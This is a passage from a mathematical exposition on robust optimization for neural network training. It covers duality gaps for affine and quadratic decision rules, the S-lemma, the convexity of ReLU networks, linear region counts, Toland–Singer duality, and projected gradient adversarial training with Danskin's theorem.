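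On the triangle, however, affine rules also give 3. The rule for the edge between i and j must be at least 1 at any δ with δᵢ = 1 and δⱼ = −1, and also at −δ. An affine function's value at zero is the average of its values at δ and −δ, so each rule is at least 1 at zero. The sum of the three rules is therefore at least 3 there, although h(0) = 0. The same argument shows that affine rules cannot improve on the termwise bound when a sum of terms that are even in δ is maximized over a norm ball.

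The Fenchel bound is infinite for h, as it was for the logistic loss, because no affine function stays above h everywhere. If the affine function only has to stay above h on the box, the best bound is exact, even with slope zero, but computing it means maximizing h over the box, which is the original problem. Gorissen and den Hertog split the function into its terms and take each term's conjugate over the uncertainty set, which is easy to compute. They prove that the resulting dual is equivalent to the affine rules, so its duality gap on the triangle is 1.

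The gap can be much larger in other problems. *A Copositive Approach for Two-Stage Adjustable Robust Optimization with Uncertain Right-Hand Sides* (Xu and Burer, 2016) studies linear problems in which some decisions are made after the uncertain data become known, a class that includes sums of maxima like h. On one family of instances, affine rules leave an arbitrarily large gap, while the paper's semidefinite approximation solves them exactly in polynomial time.

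### How large the gaps are in practice

Gorissen and den Hertog compare the methods on small examples and three applied problems. The table gives the optimal worst-case value from each method, with the triangle added for comparison.

| Problem | Termwise | Affine rules | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle graph | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Four maxima on a square | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Radiotherapy planning | 230.0 | 143.1 | 137.6 |
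| Regression with measurement errors | 224.1 | 194.1 | 92.0 |
| Inventory planning | 120 | 120 | 48.75 |

In the second row, the function is the sum of max(0, ±δ₁ ± δ₂) over all four combinations of signs. Each term can reach 2, so adding the separate maxima gives 8. The affine rules pair opposite terms into |δ₁ + δ₂| and |δ₁ − δ₂|, which can each reach 2, but do not account for one being zero whenever the other is 2.

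The inventory problem covers 12 periods, with a cost of 1 per unit held in stock and 2 per unit of unmet demand. Demand varies within a Euclidean ball of radius 10, cut off at zero. Affine rules did not lower the reported cost, and the resulting order policy had a true worst case of 93.3, nearly twice the optimum. The authors did better by splitting the sum into two blocks of six periods, writing each block as a single maximum of 2⁶ = 64 linear functions, and adding the two worst cases. This gave a bound of 68.6 and a policy with a true worst case of 54.2, in less than a minute.

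The regression results show a risk for any method that trains on an upper bound: a tighter bound gives a better guarantee for fixed parameters, but minimizing it does not always lead to more robust parameters. On average, affine rules gave a tighter bound than the termwise approach, but the line that minimized the affine bound had a true worst case of 99.3, compared with 92.1 for the termwise line and 92.0 for ordinary regression with no protection. The termwise solution was better than the affine one in 98 percent of the 1,000 datasets.

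Exact methods avoid this problem when the computation is small enough. One can enumerate either the vertices of U or the pieces of the function. Choosing one affine piece from each term gives an affine function, whose maximum over U follows from the dual norm. The largest of these maxima is the exact worst case. With n hidden ReLU neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of pieces, so this method works for networks with few neurons and many inputs, while vertex enumeration on a box works in the opposite case.

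A mixed-integer program can often find the best combination without trying them all. For each term it has binary variables zⱼ, exactly one of which equals 1, and it maximizes the sum of the y subject to

y ≤ cⱼ·δ + bⱼ + M(1 − zⱼ).

The constant M is so large that the inequality matters only for the chosen piece. Gorissen and den Hertog solved a problem with 50 terms of three pieces each on a 50-dimensional box in less than a minute. Their enumeration code handled 150 million affine functions per minute. At that rate, enumerating the 3⁵⁰ combinations would take about nine billion years. For 20 terms of two pieces each on an ellipsoid, enumeration was 32 times as fast as the other method.

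### Quadratic functions and the S-lemma

Quadratic decision rules give tighter bounds than affine ones. On the triangle, the rule ½ + (δᵢ − δⱼ)²/8 is always at least |δᵢ − δⱼ|/2, because it exceeds it by (|δᵢ − δⱼ| − 2)²/8. The three rules add up to at most 2.5 on the box, halfway between the affine bound and the true value. On the square, the best quadratic rules that Gorissen and den Hertog tried gave 2.83 instead of 4.

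Using such rules requires maximizing a quadratic function, which is NP-hard on a box. At the vertices of the box, (δᵢ − δⱼ)²/4 equals |δᵢ − δⱼ|/2, so maximizing the sum of these squares also encodes maximum cut. On a Euclidean ball, the problem is tractable for any quadratic function.

Let f(δ) = δᵀQδ + 2q·δ + c, with no condition on the symmetric matrix Q, and let r(δ) = ε² − ‖δ‖² with ε > 0. According to the S-lemma, f(δ) ≤ m holds for every δ in the ball exactly when there is a single λ ≥ 0 such that

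f(δ) + λ·r(δ) ≤ m for all δ.

The smallest m that satisfies the second condition is the value of the Lagrangian dual, so the duality gap is zero. The lemma also holds when r is any other quadratic function that is positive at some point.

The case f(δ) = δᵀQδ shows why the gap disappears. Let μ be the largest eigenvalue of Q, assumed positive. The maximum of f on the ball is με², attained by an eigenvector of length ε. With λ = μ, the Lagrangian is δᵀ(Q − μI)δ + με², where I is the identity matrix. The quadratic penalty is just large enough that Q − μI has no positive eigenvalue, so the Lagrangian is concave and never exceeds με².

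For the function δ² + δ from the beginning of the section, with r(δ) = 1 − δ², the Lagrangian is (1 − λ)δ² + δ + λ. Its maximum is infinite for λ ≤ 1 and equals λ + 1/(4(λ − 1)) for λ > 1. The best multiplier is λ = 1.5, which gives 2, the true maximum. If we instead describe the same interval by r(δ) = 1 − |δ|, the dual bound is infinite because δ² outgrows λ|δ| for every λ.

In a robust constraint, the S-lemma replaces the maximum over δ with a linear matrix inequality, which requires that a matrix depending linearly on the unknowns have no negative eigenvalue. This makes quadratic rules usable on a Euclidean ball, where Gorissen and den Hertog use them. But the lemma covers only one quadratic constraint, and a box needs a constraint δᵢ² ≤ ε² for each entry, so a gap can reappear between the true maximum and the Lagrangian dual. For example, when ε = 1, the sum of (δᵢ − δⱼ)²/4 over the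 three edges of a triangle has a maximum of 2, but the dual gives 2.25. This dual is a simple case of the semidefinite bounds used for networks.

### Safe approximations for general convex functions

Many convex losses, such as the cross-entropy of a linear classifier with three or more classes, are neither quadratic nor sums of maxima. This cross-entropy is a log-sum-exp of affine functions of δ, so it is convex in the perturbation, and evaluating it at the 2d vertices of a sum-norm ball gives the exact worst case on that ball. On a box or a Euclidean ball, one usually has to settle for a safe approximation.

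An early method by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim covers convex functions that, like h, are positively homogeneous, meaning that doubling the input doubles the value. Such a function's value at a sum of vectors is at most the sum of its values at each vector. The method therefore splits the perturbation into its coordinates and bounds h(δ) by Σ |δᵢ|·aᵢ, where aᵢ is the larger of h(eᵢ) and h(−eᵢ), and eᵢ is the i-th unit vector. On the triangle every aᵢ is 1, so the bound on the box is again 3. On a sum-norm ball the bound is exact, because it reaches its maximum at a vertex where it equals h.

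Roos and colleagues cover a wider class in *Tractable approximation of hard uncertain optimization problems* (2018), including log-sum-exp functions, norms, convex quadratics, negative entropy and sums of maxima. Their method starts from the fact that a convex function is the maximum of the affine functions below it. For a ReLU this means

max(0, t) = max { w·t : 0 ≤ w ≤ 1 }.

The inner problem becomes a joint maximization over δ and the weights w. If U is a polyhedron, then for fixed w the maximization over δ is a linear program, and duality turns it into a minimization over new variables z. The result is a two-stage problem, a maximum over w of a minimum over z, in which w is the uncertain quantity and z may adjust to it. Affine rules therefore apply, now with z as an affine function of w.

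The original nonlinearity is now in the set of allowed w, but the problem can still be difficult. For the triangle, each |δᵢ − δⱼ| is the maximum of w·(δᵢ − δⱼ) over −1 ≤ w ≤ 1, with one w per edge. Maximizing over δ leaves (|w₁ − w₂| + |w₂ − w₃| + |w₃ − w₁|)/2 to be maximized over a box. This is the triangle problem again, and affine rules again give 3.

Bertsimas, den Hertog and colleagues (2022), in *Robust convex optimization*, start from the same joint maximization over δ and w. The only troublesome terms are products such as p = wδ. They treat each product as a new variable and derive constraints on it by multiplying known inequalities. For a ReLU weight between 0 and 1 and a perturbation entry between −1 and 1, multiplying w ≥ 0 by 1 − δ ≥ 0 gives w − p ≥ 0. The other three pairs of inequalities give

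w + p ≥ 0,  1 − w − δ + p ≥ 0,  1 − w + δ − p ≥ 0.

The method then drops the requirement that p equal wδ and keeps only these consequences of it. The relaxed set is convex and the objective is linear, so the Fenchel recipe from the concave case gives a robust counterpart. Multiplying more pairs of constraints, including nonlinear ones, gives successively tighter approximations.

The approach assumes that explicit convex inequalities describe both U and the set of allowed w. It works best when U has linear constraints to multiply. The description of a Euclidean ball has none, so the authors add the redundant limits −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε. For polyhedral sets, the first level of the hierarchy coincides with the affine rules of Roos and colleagues, and it is exact if the function is a single maximum of affine functions. For a quadratic function on an ellipsoid, relaxing the matrix of products δδᵀ to a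 semidefinite constraint gives the same counterpart as the S-lemma.

In a control problem that the S-lemma solves exactly, the third level came within 5 percent of the optimum with a fraction of the computation. On random problems with 100 log-sum-exp constraints and 6 to 20 uncertain parameters, the best versions halved the average gap left by the two older approaches but took more than twice as long. Adding a semidefinite constraint on the products made no difference in that test.

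The joint problem also yields lower bounds. With w fixed, the best δ comes from maximizing a linear function, and with δ fixed, the best w is easy to find. For a ReLU network with non-negative output weights, the best w indicates which neurons are active. Alternating between these two steps never lowers the value, but it can stop at a local maximum.

Image classifiers are far larger than these test problems. For each data point, a single hidden layer with 1,000 neurons and 784 inputs has 784,000 products of a weight and a perturbation entry, each with four linear constraints. All of these approximations also require the function to be convex in δ, and a ReLU network generally is not when some of its output weights are negative.

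## ReLU networks: neither convex nor concave

The approximations for convex losses cover a ReLU network with one hidden layer if its output weights are non-negative. A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show what a negative weight changes:

g(δ) = 2·max(0, δ) − 3·max(0, δ − ½).

Let g be a score difference, up to a constant, and let δ range over the interval from −1 to 1. The first neuron becomes active at δ = 0 and the second at δ = ½, so this two-neuron example has three linear pieces:

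| Perturbation | Active neurons | g(δ) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ δ ≤ 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0 ≤ δ ≤ ½ | first | 2δ, rising from 0 to 1 | 2 |
| ½ ≤ δ ≤ 1 | both | 3/2 − δ, falling from 1 to ½ | −1 |

The maximum of g is 1, at δ = ½. The function is not concave, because its slope rises from 0 to 2 at δ = 0. The segment joining the points on the graph at δ = −½ and δ = ½ has height ½ at δ = 0, which is above g(0) = 0. The function is also not convex, because its slope falls from 2 to −1 at δ = ½. The segment joining the points at δ = 0 and δ = 1 has height ¼ at δ = ½, which is below g(½) = 1.

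The function g is flat to the left of zero, so an uphill search that starts there stops at the value 0, below the global maximum. This could not happen if g were concave, because every local maximum of a concave function is global. Nor is g convex, since a convex function reaches its maximum at an end of the interval, and the values of g at the two ends, 0 and ½, are both below its maximum.

### Weight signs and kinks

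Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025) prove in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* that a network with one hidden layer is convex exactly when no output weight is negative, assuming that every hidden neuron depends on the input and that no two neurons switch on or off along the same hyperplane. They consider a point where a single neuron switches on. Crossing its hyperplane changes the slope in the direction of travel by a positive factor times the neuron's output weight, so a negative weight produces a downward kink, which a convex function cannot have. The assumption about hyperplanes matters because two kinks in the same place can cancel, as in max(0, δ) − max(0, −δ) = δ.

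The network is concave exactly when no output weight is positive, which follows from applying the same result to the negative of the network. A network with at least one positive and one negative output weight is therefore neither convex nor concave. If the signs were independent coin flips, all the output weights of a network with 20 hidden neurons would have the same sign in about one case in 524,000.

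Even a network without negative weights can have a score difference that is neither convex nor concave, because taking the difference subtracts the true class's output weights from the wrong class's. The two-neuron example could arise this way from two convex scores, 2·max(0, δ) for the wrong class and 3·max(0, δ − ½) for the true class.

These results concern the whole input space, but a small uncertainty set may contain only some of the kinks. On the interval from −¼ to ¼, for instance, g equals 2·max(0, δ), which is convex. If no neuron switches anywhere in U, the network is affine there and the dual-norm formula is exact, but this may hold only for a very small radius.

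A deeper network is convex if all its weights from the second layer on are non-negative. The first layer is affine, the ReLU is convex and never decreases, and both a non-negative combination of convex functions and the ReLU of a convex function are convex. Input-convex neural networks build this sign rule into the architecture. A negative weight in a middle layer can produce both kinds of kink even if the last layer has only positive weights. For example, a network with two hidden layers can compute max(0, 1 − |δ|), using first-layer neurons max(0, δ) and max(0, −δ) and weights of −1 between the hidden layers. The graph is a tent with upward kinks at −1 and 1 and a downward kink at 0.

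The sign rule is sufficient but not necessary once there are two hidden layers. Gagneux and colleagues give this convex function of two inputs as an example, with uᵢ = max(0, xᵢ):

max(0, −u₁ + u₂ − 1) + max(0, 2u₁ + u₂ − ½).

The first term has a negative weight on u₁, but that term is positive only if u₂ exceeds 1 + u₁. The second term is then also positive and contributes a weight of 2. The total weight on u₁ is therefore never negative, so the function is convex at every kink. No input-convex network with two hidden layers of two neurons each can compute this function.

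To test a network for convexity, it is enough to check a single pair of points, one on each side, for each boundary between neighbouring linear pieces. Gagneux and colleagues turn this into an exact test, which they describe as practical for small networks.

Cross-entropy is a further source of curvature in the loss. With two classes, it is log(1 + exp(d)), where d is the score difference. This increases with d, so the loss has kinks in the same places as d, and they bend the same way. With any number of classes, every score difference is affine within a linear piece, so cross-entropy is a log-sum-exp of affine functions there and hence convex. If the loss were also concave on U, it would be affine on each piece, which is possible only if all the score differences are constant. The cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network is therefore concave in the perturbation only if no allowed perturbation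 changes it.

### How many pieces depth can create

A network with one input and a single hidden layer of n neurons has at most n + 1 linear pieces. A deeper network can have many more because it can fold the input repeatedly. The function t(δ) = 2·max(0, δ) − 4·max(0, δ − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as δ goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a second copy produces two peaks, because the second copy's input covers the interval from 0 to 1 twice, once rising and once falling. Ten copies in sequence use 20 neurons and have 1,024 pieces on this interval, with 512 peaks of equal height, while a single layer of 20 neurons would have at most 21 pieces.

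Guido Montúfar and colleagues extended this construction to many inputs in 2014. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) restates their result that some networks with n₀ inputs and H hidden layers of n neurons have at least p^(n₀H) linear regions, where p is n/n₀ rounded down. For 10 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the bound is 10⁵⁰ regions. The bound grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

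These are the most favourable weights, and measured region counts are much lower. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimates an average of about 7,060 regions for four layers of 128 neurons, while the theoretical upper bound is about 4·10¹⁵. Going from two to four layers at this width raised the estimate by only about 60 percent.

The number of linear regions also depends on how a region is defined. A definition may refer to the set of active neurons or only to the function the network computes. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) distinguishes six definitions in common use. For a network with six hidden neurons that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)), these definitions give between three and seven regions.

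Counting the regions exactly is intractable under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. Stargalla and colleagues show that with two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard. A network with a single region is affine, so recognizing an affine network can be hard, even though the dual-norm formula solves that case immediately.

### The gap in the Fenchel counterpart

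The Fenchel bound σ(v) − f∗(v) remains valid without concavity, but the conjugate no longer determines the function. *Playing with Duality* (2014) similarly notes for minimization that the conjugate of a non-convex function exists and is convex, but that taking the conjugate twice returns the original function only if that function is convex and satisfies mild technical conditions.

For the two-neuron example, the conjugate over the whole line is the smallest value of vδ − g(δ). If v > 0, this expression falls without limit as δ goes to minus infinity, and if v < −1 it falls without limit in the other direction. For slopes between −1 and 0 the minimum is at δ = ½, which gives

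g∗(v) = v/2 − 1.

The affine functions that the dual can use are therefore the lines 1 + v·(δ − ½), all of which pass through the peak of g. On the interval from −¼ to ¼ the support function is |v|/4, and the bound is

σ(v) − g∗(v) = |v|/4 + 1 − v/2 = 1 + ¾|v|.

The best choice is v = 0, which gives a bound of 1. The true maximum on this interval is ½, at δ = ¼, so the duality gap is ½.

The conjugate depends only on the concave envelope of g, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below g. Over the whole line, this envelope equals 1 for δ ≤ ½ and 3/2 − δ for δ ≥ ½. It cannot slope upward anywhere, because a concave function with a positive slope at some point would fall below zero far enough to the left. Since it must be at least 1 at δ = ½, it is at least 1 everywhere to the left. The Fenchel dual gives the exact maximum of this envelope over U, but the envelope omits the flat part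 of g and its rise.

As a result, the bound is 1 for every radius ε. The true maximum is 2ε for ε up to ½ and 1 above that, so the gap is largest for the smallest perturbations. At ε = 0.01, the true maximum is 0.02, but the bound is still 1 because the peak that determines it is at δ = ½, far outside the allowed interval.

Such a gap can leave a safe prediction uncertified. Suppose the full score difference is g(δ) − ¾ and the radius is ¼. The worst perturbation gives −¼, so the prediction is safe, but the Fenchel bound is ¼, which is positive and so cannot rule out a misclassification.

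For many networks the bound is infinite. If the second output weight in the example is −1 instead of −3, the slopes of the three pieces are 0, 2 and 1. An affine function that stays above the network needs a slope of at most 0 on the far left and at least 1 on the far right. No slope satisfies both conditions, so the bound is infinite for every radius.

### Restricting the conjugate to the uncertainty set

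Perturbations outside U cause the gap, so an obvious repair is to take the conjugate over U only:

g∗ᵁ(v) = min { v·δ − g(δ) : δ ∈ U }.

The bound σ(v) − g∗ᵁ(v) is still valid. On the interval from −¼ to ¼, the concave envelope is now the line ¼ + δ, which meets g at both ends and has a maximum of ½. The slope v = 1 gives a bound of ¼ + ¼ = ½, so there is no longer a gap.

It disappears for any function that has a maximum on U, whatever its shape. As in the maximum-cut example, slope zero gives the exact bound, because −g∗ᵁ(0) is the maximum of g over U, but computing that maximum is the original problem. Other slopes are no easier in general, since they require maximizing the network plus a linear function over U.

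Knowing the concave envelope of g on U would solve the problem, since the envelope is easy to maximize and has the same maximum as g. On the interval from −1 to 1, the envelope is ⅔(δ + 1) up to δ = ½ and 3/2 − δ beyond it. With d inputs, the envelope's value at δ is the largest weighted average of network outputs over sets of perturbations in U that average to δ under the same weights. Up to d + 1 perturbations may be needed, so computing the envelope at even one point requires searching over all of them jointly.

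Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2023), in *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks*, consider optimizing the envelope directly. They start from the fact that every ReLU network is a minimum of maxima of affine functions. The two-neuron example is

g(δ) = min { max(0, 2δ), 3/2 − δ }.

Anderson and colleagues work with minimization, where the convex envelope plays the same role. They report that it is difficult to find conditions under which the direct approach is valid on its whole feasible set, and they optimize over probability distributions instead.

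### Penalizing the size of the perturbation

The Lagrangian dual offers another way to keep distant peaks out of the bound. With the constraint written as ε − ‖δ‖ ≥ 0, the bound for a multiplier λ ≥ 0 is

q(λ) = max { g(δ) + λ(ε − ‖δ‖) : all δ }.

This dual is never worse than the Fenchel dual over the whole space. For any slope v, setting λ = ‖v‖∗ gives v·δ ≤ λ‖δ‖, so replacing the linear term v·δ with λ‖δ‖ cannot raise the bound.

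In the two-neuron example with radius ¼, the best multiplier is λ = 2. The Lagrangian is then 2δ + 2(¼ − δ) = ½ between δ = 0 and δ = ½, and lower everywhere else. The bound is therefore exact, even though g is not concave. This works because the penalty grows with distance in both directions, which lowers the peak at δ = ½ to ½.

A small change in the input brings the gap back. Shifting the data point left by ¼ makes the function g(δ − ¼). With radius ½, the true maximum is ½, at δ = ½. The best multiplier is λ = 4/3, for which the Lagrangian reaches its maximum of 2/3 both at δ = 0 and at the peak, δ = ¾. This multiplier is best because a larger one raises the value at δ = 0 and a smaller one raises it at the peak.

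Evaluating q(λ) also requires a non-concave maximization. In one dimension, we can check every kink, but doing so for a large network is as impractical as solving the original problem by listing its pieces.

### Differences of convex functions and Toland–Singer duality

A duality theorem does exist for functions that are neither convex nor concave, if they can be written as a difference of two convex functions. The two-neuron example already has this form, with g = p − q, p(δ) = 2·max(0, δ) and q(δ) = 3·max(0, δ − ½).

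Every ReLU network has such a decomposition. Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues (2026), in *DCEmbed*, use a recursion that Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues published in 2024. Suppose each neuron in one layer is a difference G − H of convex functions. The input to a neuron in the next layer is a weighted sum of these differences plus a bias. Collect every G with a positive weight and every H with a negative weight, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, into a function A. Collect the other terms in the same way into B. Both are convex, and the neuron's input is A − B plus the bias, which one can add to A. Then

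max(0, A − B) = max(A, B) − B,

which is again a difference of convex functions. Because the weights enter through their absolute values, the two parts can grow quickly with depth even if their difference remains small.

Toland–Singer duality concerns the extreme values of such differences. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) traces the theory to work that John Toland published in 1978 and 1979. For the inner maximization it takes the form

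max { p(δ) − q(δ) : δ ∈ U } = max over v of { q*ᵁ(v) − p*(v) },

where the star denotes the convex conjugate:

p*(v) = max { v·δ − p(δ) : all δ },  q*ᵁ(v) = max { v·δ − q(δ) : δ ∈ U }.

*Integrality of Subgradients and Biconjugates of Integrally Convex Functions* (2018) sets out the proof in two steps for functions of integers. Because p is convex, it equals the largest of the affine functions below it, so p(δ) is the maximum of v·δ − p*(v) over v. Substituting this into p − q turns the problem into a maximization over both δ and v. The two maximizations can be done in either order, and doing the one over δ first leaves q*ᵁ(v) − p*(v) to be maximized over v, with the order of subtraction reversed. *Information Geometry of Gradient Flows* (2026) identifies this reversal as the reason the theorem does not require the difference itself to be convex.

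On the interval from −1 to 1, p*(v) is zero for slopes v between 0 and 2 and infinite otherwise. For these slopes, vδ − q(δ) rises until δ = ½ and then falls, so q*ᵁ(v) = v/2. The dual problem maximizes v/2 over these slopes and gives 1, the true maximum of g. On the interval from −¼ to ¼, where the ordinary Fenchel dual left a gap of ½, the dual maximizes |v|/4 over the same slopes and gives ½, which is also exact.

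Unlike in the restricted Fenchel dual, the objective is now easy to evaluate at a given slope, because each conjugate only requires maximizing a concave function. Sreekumar and colleagues show that each convex part of a ReLU network is the value of a linear program with one extra variable and two inequalities per hidden neuron, so when U is polyhedral, the conjugates are also values of linear programs.

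The difficulty is now in choosing v. A conjugate is convex, so the dual of the two-neuron example maximizes a convex function over an interval of slopes, and the dual of a general network again maximizes a difference of two convex functions. In one dimension, comparing the two ends of the interval is enough. With n hidden neurons of positive output weight in a single layer, the same approach leads to 2ⁿ on/off combinations of these neurons. Fixing one combination leaves a concave problem in δ, but solving the full problem still requires searching the combinations. *Solving polyhedral d.c. optimization problems via concave minimization* (2019) treats piecewise linear problems of this kind by reducing them to concave minimization, which is convex maximization with the sign reversed.

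The dual is also a maximization, so it cannot merge with the outer minimization over θ. Any single value of v gives only a lower bound on the true maximum, as an attack does. On the interval from −1 to 1, for example, the slope v = 1 gives ½, but the true maximum is 1.

Sreekumar and colleagues therefore use the decomposition for a local heuristic. When adapted to maximize g, the heuristic replaces the convex part p with its tangent at the current point, maximizes the resulting concave function, and repeats. If it starts at δ = ¼, the tangent is 2δ and the next point is ½, the global maximum. If it starts at δ = −½, the tangent is zero and the method can stay there.

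For the interval from −¼ to ¼, where the true maximum is ½, the four duals compare as follows:

| Dual problem | Value | What fails for general networks |
|---|---|---|
| Fenchel, conjugate over the whole line | 1 | Strong duality |
| Fenchel, conjugate over U | ½ | Computing the conjugate |
| Lagrangian with a penalty on the norm | ½ | Strong duality for some inputs and radii, and computing q(λ) |
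| Toland–Singer | ½ | Maximizing over the slope |

### Two obstacles to a robust counterpart for training

Bertsimas and colleagues name two obstacles to using robust optimization in network training. The first is that neural networks "are neither convex nor concave functions." The second is that "the robust counterpart needs to preserve the scalability of the model", which is difficult because of the extra variables and constraints for each data point.

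The two obstacles, shape and scale, are linked because the most direct way to handle the shape makes the problem much larger. One could apply the exact linear formula to each linear piece of the network and take the largest result, as in the enumeration for convex losses. Bertsimas and colleagues consider this approach but reject it because of the additional variables. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, one dual vector per image already adds 47 million variables. If each uncertainty set met 1,000 pieces and every piece needed its own dual vector, the total would rise to about 47 billion.

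The pieces also move during training. The second neuron of the example switches on at δ = ½ because its bias is −½. A training step that changes this bias to −0.2 moves the kink to 0.2, inside the interval from −¼ to ¼, so the network has three pieces there instead of two. A counterpart built from the old list of pieces would no longer describe the network.

Replacing the loss by its first-order approximation at δ = 0 avoids both obstacles, because the dual-norm formula applies without extra variables. But Bertsimas and colleagues call this approximation very inaccurate because the loss is usually highly nonlinear, and in their experiments training with it generally performed worse than training on adversarial examples. In the two-neuron example, the slope is zero at an input slightly to the left of the first kink, so under the approximation no perturbation changes the score difference, even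 if the radius is large enough to reach the peak.

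## Adversarial training by local search

Practitioners usually train robust networks without solving a dual problem. For each training point, they search for a harmful perturbation by gradient ascent and adjust the parameters as if the one they find were the worst. Mądry and colleagues made this method, called adversarial training, the standard approach. It needs no extra variables, because the trainer discards each perturbation after one use. However, it reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

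### Projected gradient ascent

The attack starts at some δ in U, takes a step that increases the loss, and moves back to the nearest point of U if the step has left it. It repeats this a fixed number of times. Under the maximum norm, the usual step changes every entry of δ by the same amount η, in the direction given by the sign of its partial derivative, and then clips each entry to the range from −ε to ε:

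δ ← clip(δ + η·sign(∇δ L(θ, x + δ, y))).

The step uses the sign of the gradient because, by the dual-norm formula, this increases the linearized loss the most among all steps whose entries are at most η in absolute value. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε from δ = 0, which finds the worst perturbation for the first-order approximation of the loss.

For each small batch, training runs the attack on every point with θ fixed. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the attacked inputs, treating each δ as a constant, and takes a step against the average gradient. With 20 attack steps, each update of θ requires 21 gradient computations instead of one.

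The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* applies this method to a small convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with perturbations limited to a maximum-norm radius of 0.1. After ordinary training, the network misclassified 1.1 percent of the unperturbed test images and 71 percent of the attacked ones. Adversarial training reduced these errors to 0.9 and 2.8 percent. The lower error on unperturbed images is specific to MNIST, according to the tutorial.

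The tutorial then tries other attacks on the robust network. The error was 2.6 percent with a single step, 2.9 percent with 40 steps instead of 20, and 2.8 percent with 40 steps from random starting points. Since the attacks are variants of one search, they may all miss the same perturbations.

### Starting points and restarts

In the two-neuron example, g(δ) = 2·max(0, δ) − 3·max(0, δ − ½), a search that starts below zero has no gradient to follow and never reaches the maximum at ½. The same happens at the natural starting point, δ = 0, because deep-learning software usually sets the ReLU's derivative at zero to zero. From any starting point between 0 and 1, the gradient points towards ½, but a search with a fixed step size can still miss it. For example, a search that starts at 0.2 and takes steps of 0.2 ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.6, where g is 0.8 and 0.9.

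A common remedy is to restart from random points and keep the best result. If the starting points are uniform between −1 and 1, each has a one-half chance of lying below zero, so k restarts all fail with probability 2^−k. Ten restarts all fail about once in a thousand attempts.

Restarts help much less in high dimensions. Take the function g(δ₁) + … + g(δ_d), with one copy of the example for each input. A search reaches the global maximum only if every coordinate starts above zero, which has probability 2^−d. With 20 inputs, about one start in a million succeeds, and a typical start reaches only half the maximum. (One could maximize this particular function one coordinate at a time, but a gradient search does not use that structure.)

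Training can make the problem worse because it changes the loss surface the attack searches. According to the tutorial, training against attacks that always start from the same point can produce networks whose gradients are shallow at that point but steep nearby. The usual protection is to start the attacks from random points.

### Danskin's theorem

The usual justification for the parameter step is a theorem of John Danskin from 1967. Let

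φ(θ) = max { L(θ, x + δ, y) : δ ∈ U }

be the robust loss at one data point. Suppose that U is compact, that L is continuous and differentiable in θ, and that its gradient in θ is continuous in θ and δ together. Then φ has a derivative in every direction h, equal to

φ′(θ; h) = max { h·∇θL(θ, x + δ, y) : δ ∈ Δ∗ },

where Δ∗ is the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum at θ. If there is only one such perturbation, φ is differentiable, and its gradient is the ordinary gradient of L with that perturbation held fixed.

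The theorem applies even when L is not concave in δ, so it seems suited to neural networks, but it requires global maximizers. A small change in θ changes the loss only slightly at every perturbation, so a perturbation whose loss is clearly below the maximum cannot become the worst one. The slope of φ therefore depends only on the perturbations in Δ∗, and the gradient at a lower local maximum may be unrelated to that slope.

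If the search in the two-neuron example stops below zero, both neurons are inactive, so the gradient with respect to every weight is zero and training stalls, even though g reaches 1 elsewhere. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) similarly warns that a non-optimal inner solution can produce a zero direction, which leaves gradient descent unable to proceed. The tutorial reports from experience that Danskin's theorem seems closer to holding when the inner maximization is solved better.

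The attack used by Mądry and colleagues finds only local maxima, so they apply the theorem to a smaller set of perturbations in which the one it found is the worst. A gradient step then lowers the maximum loss over this smaller set, but it can leave the maximum over the full set U unchanged or even raise it.

ReLU networks also violate the theorem's differentiability condition. Suppose that the position of the second kink in the example is a trainable parameter t between 0 and 1:

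2·max(0, δ) − 3·max(0, δ − t).

On the interval from −1 to 1, the maximum is 2t, at δ = t, so its derivative with respect to t is 2. If we hold δ fixed at this worst perturbation and vary t, the slope is 3 on one side and 0 on the other. Software usually returns 0, so the derivative is wrong even when computed at the exact worst perturbation.

Such cases are common because a maximum of a ReLU network in the interior of U lies at a kink unless the network is flat there. For non-smooth losses, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* uses a more general version of the theorem that replaces the gradient with a set of generalized gradients. In the example, this set is the interval from 0 to 3, which contains the correct value but does not identify it.

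### Several worst perturbations

Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that the negative gradient at any global maximizer is a descent direction for the robust loss, provided the gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disprove this with a counterexample in which a step in this direction increases the robust loss at any learning rate.

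A small example shows how this can happen. Let θ have two entries, let δ range from −1 to 1, and let

L(θ, δ) = θ₁ + θ₂·(½ + (3/2)δ) + δ².

At θ = (0, 0) the worst perturbations are δ = 1 and δ = −1, both with a loss of 1. The gradient in θ is (1, 2) at δ = 1 and (1, −1) at δ = −1. A trainer who finds only δ = 1 and takes a step of size 0.1 against its gradient arrives at θ = (−0.1, −0.2). The loss at δ = 1 falls to 0.5, but the loss at δ = −1 rises to 1.1, so the robust loss increases. A step of the same size in the direction (−1, 0) would lower both losses to 0.9.

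This direction is the negative of a weighted average of the two gradients, with weight 1/3 on (1, 2) and 2/3 on (1, −1). In general, the steepest descent direction points opposite to the shortest weighted average of the gradients at the maximizers. Latorre and colleagues base their method, Danskin's Descent Direction, on this. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, the set of maximizers can be infinite, so the method computes a finite number of adversarial examples and optimizes the weights on their gradients.

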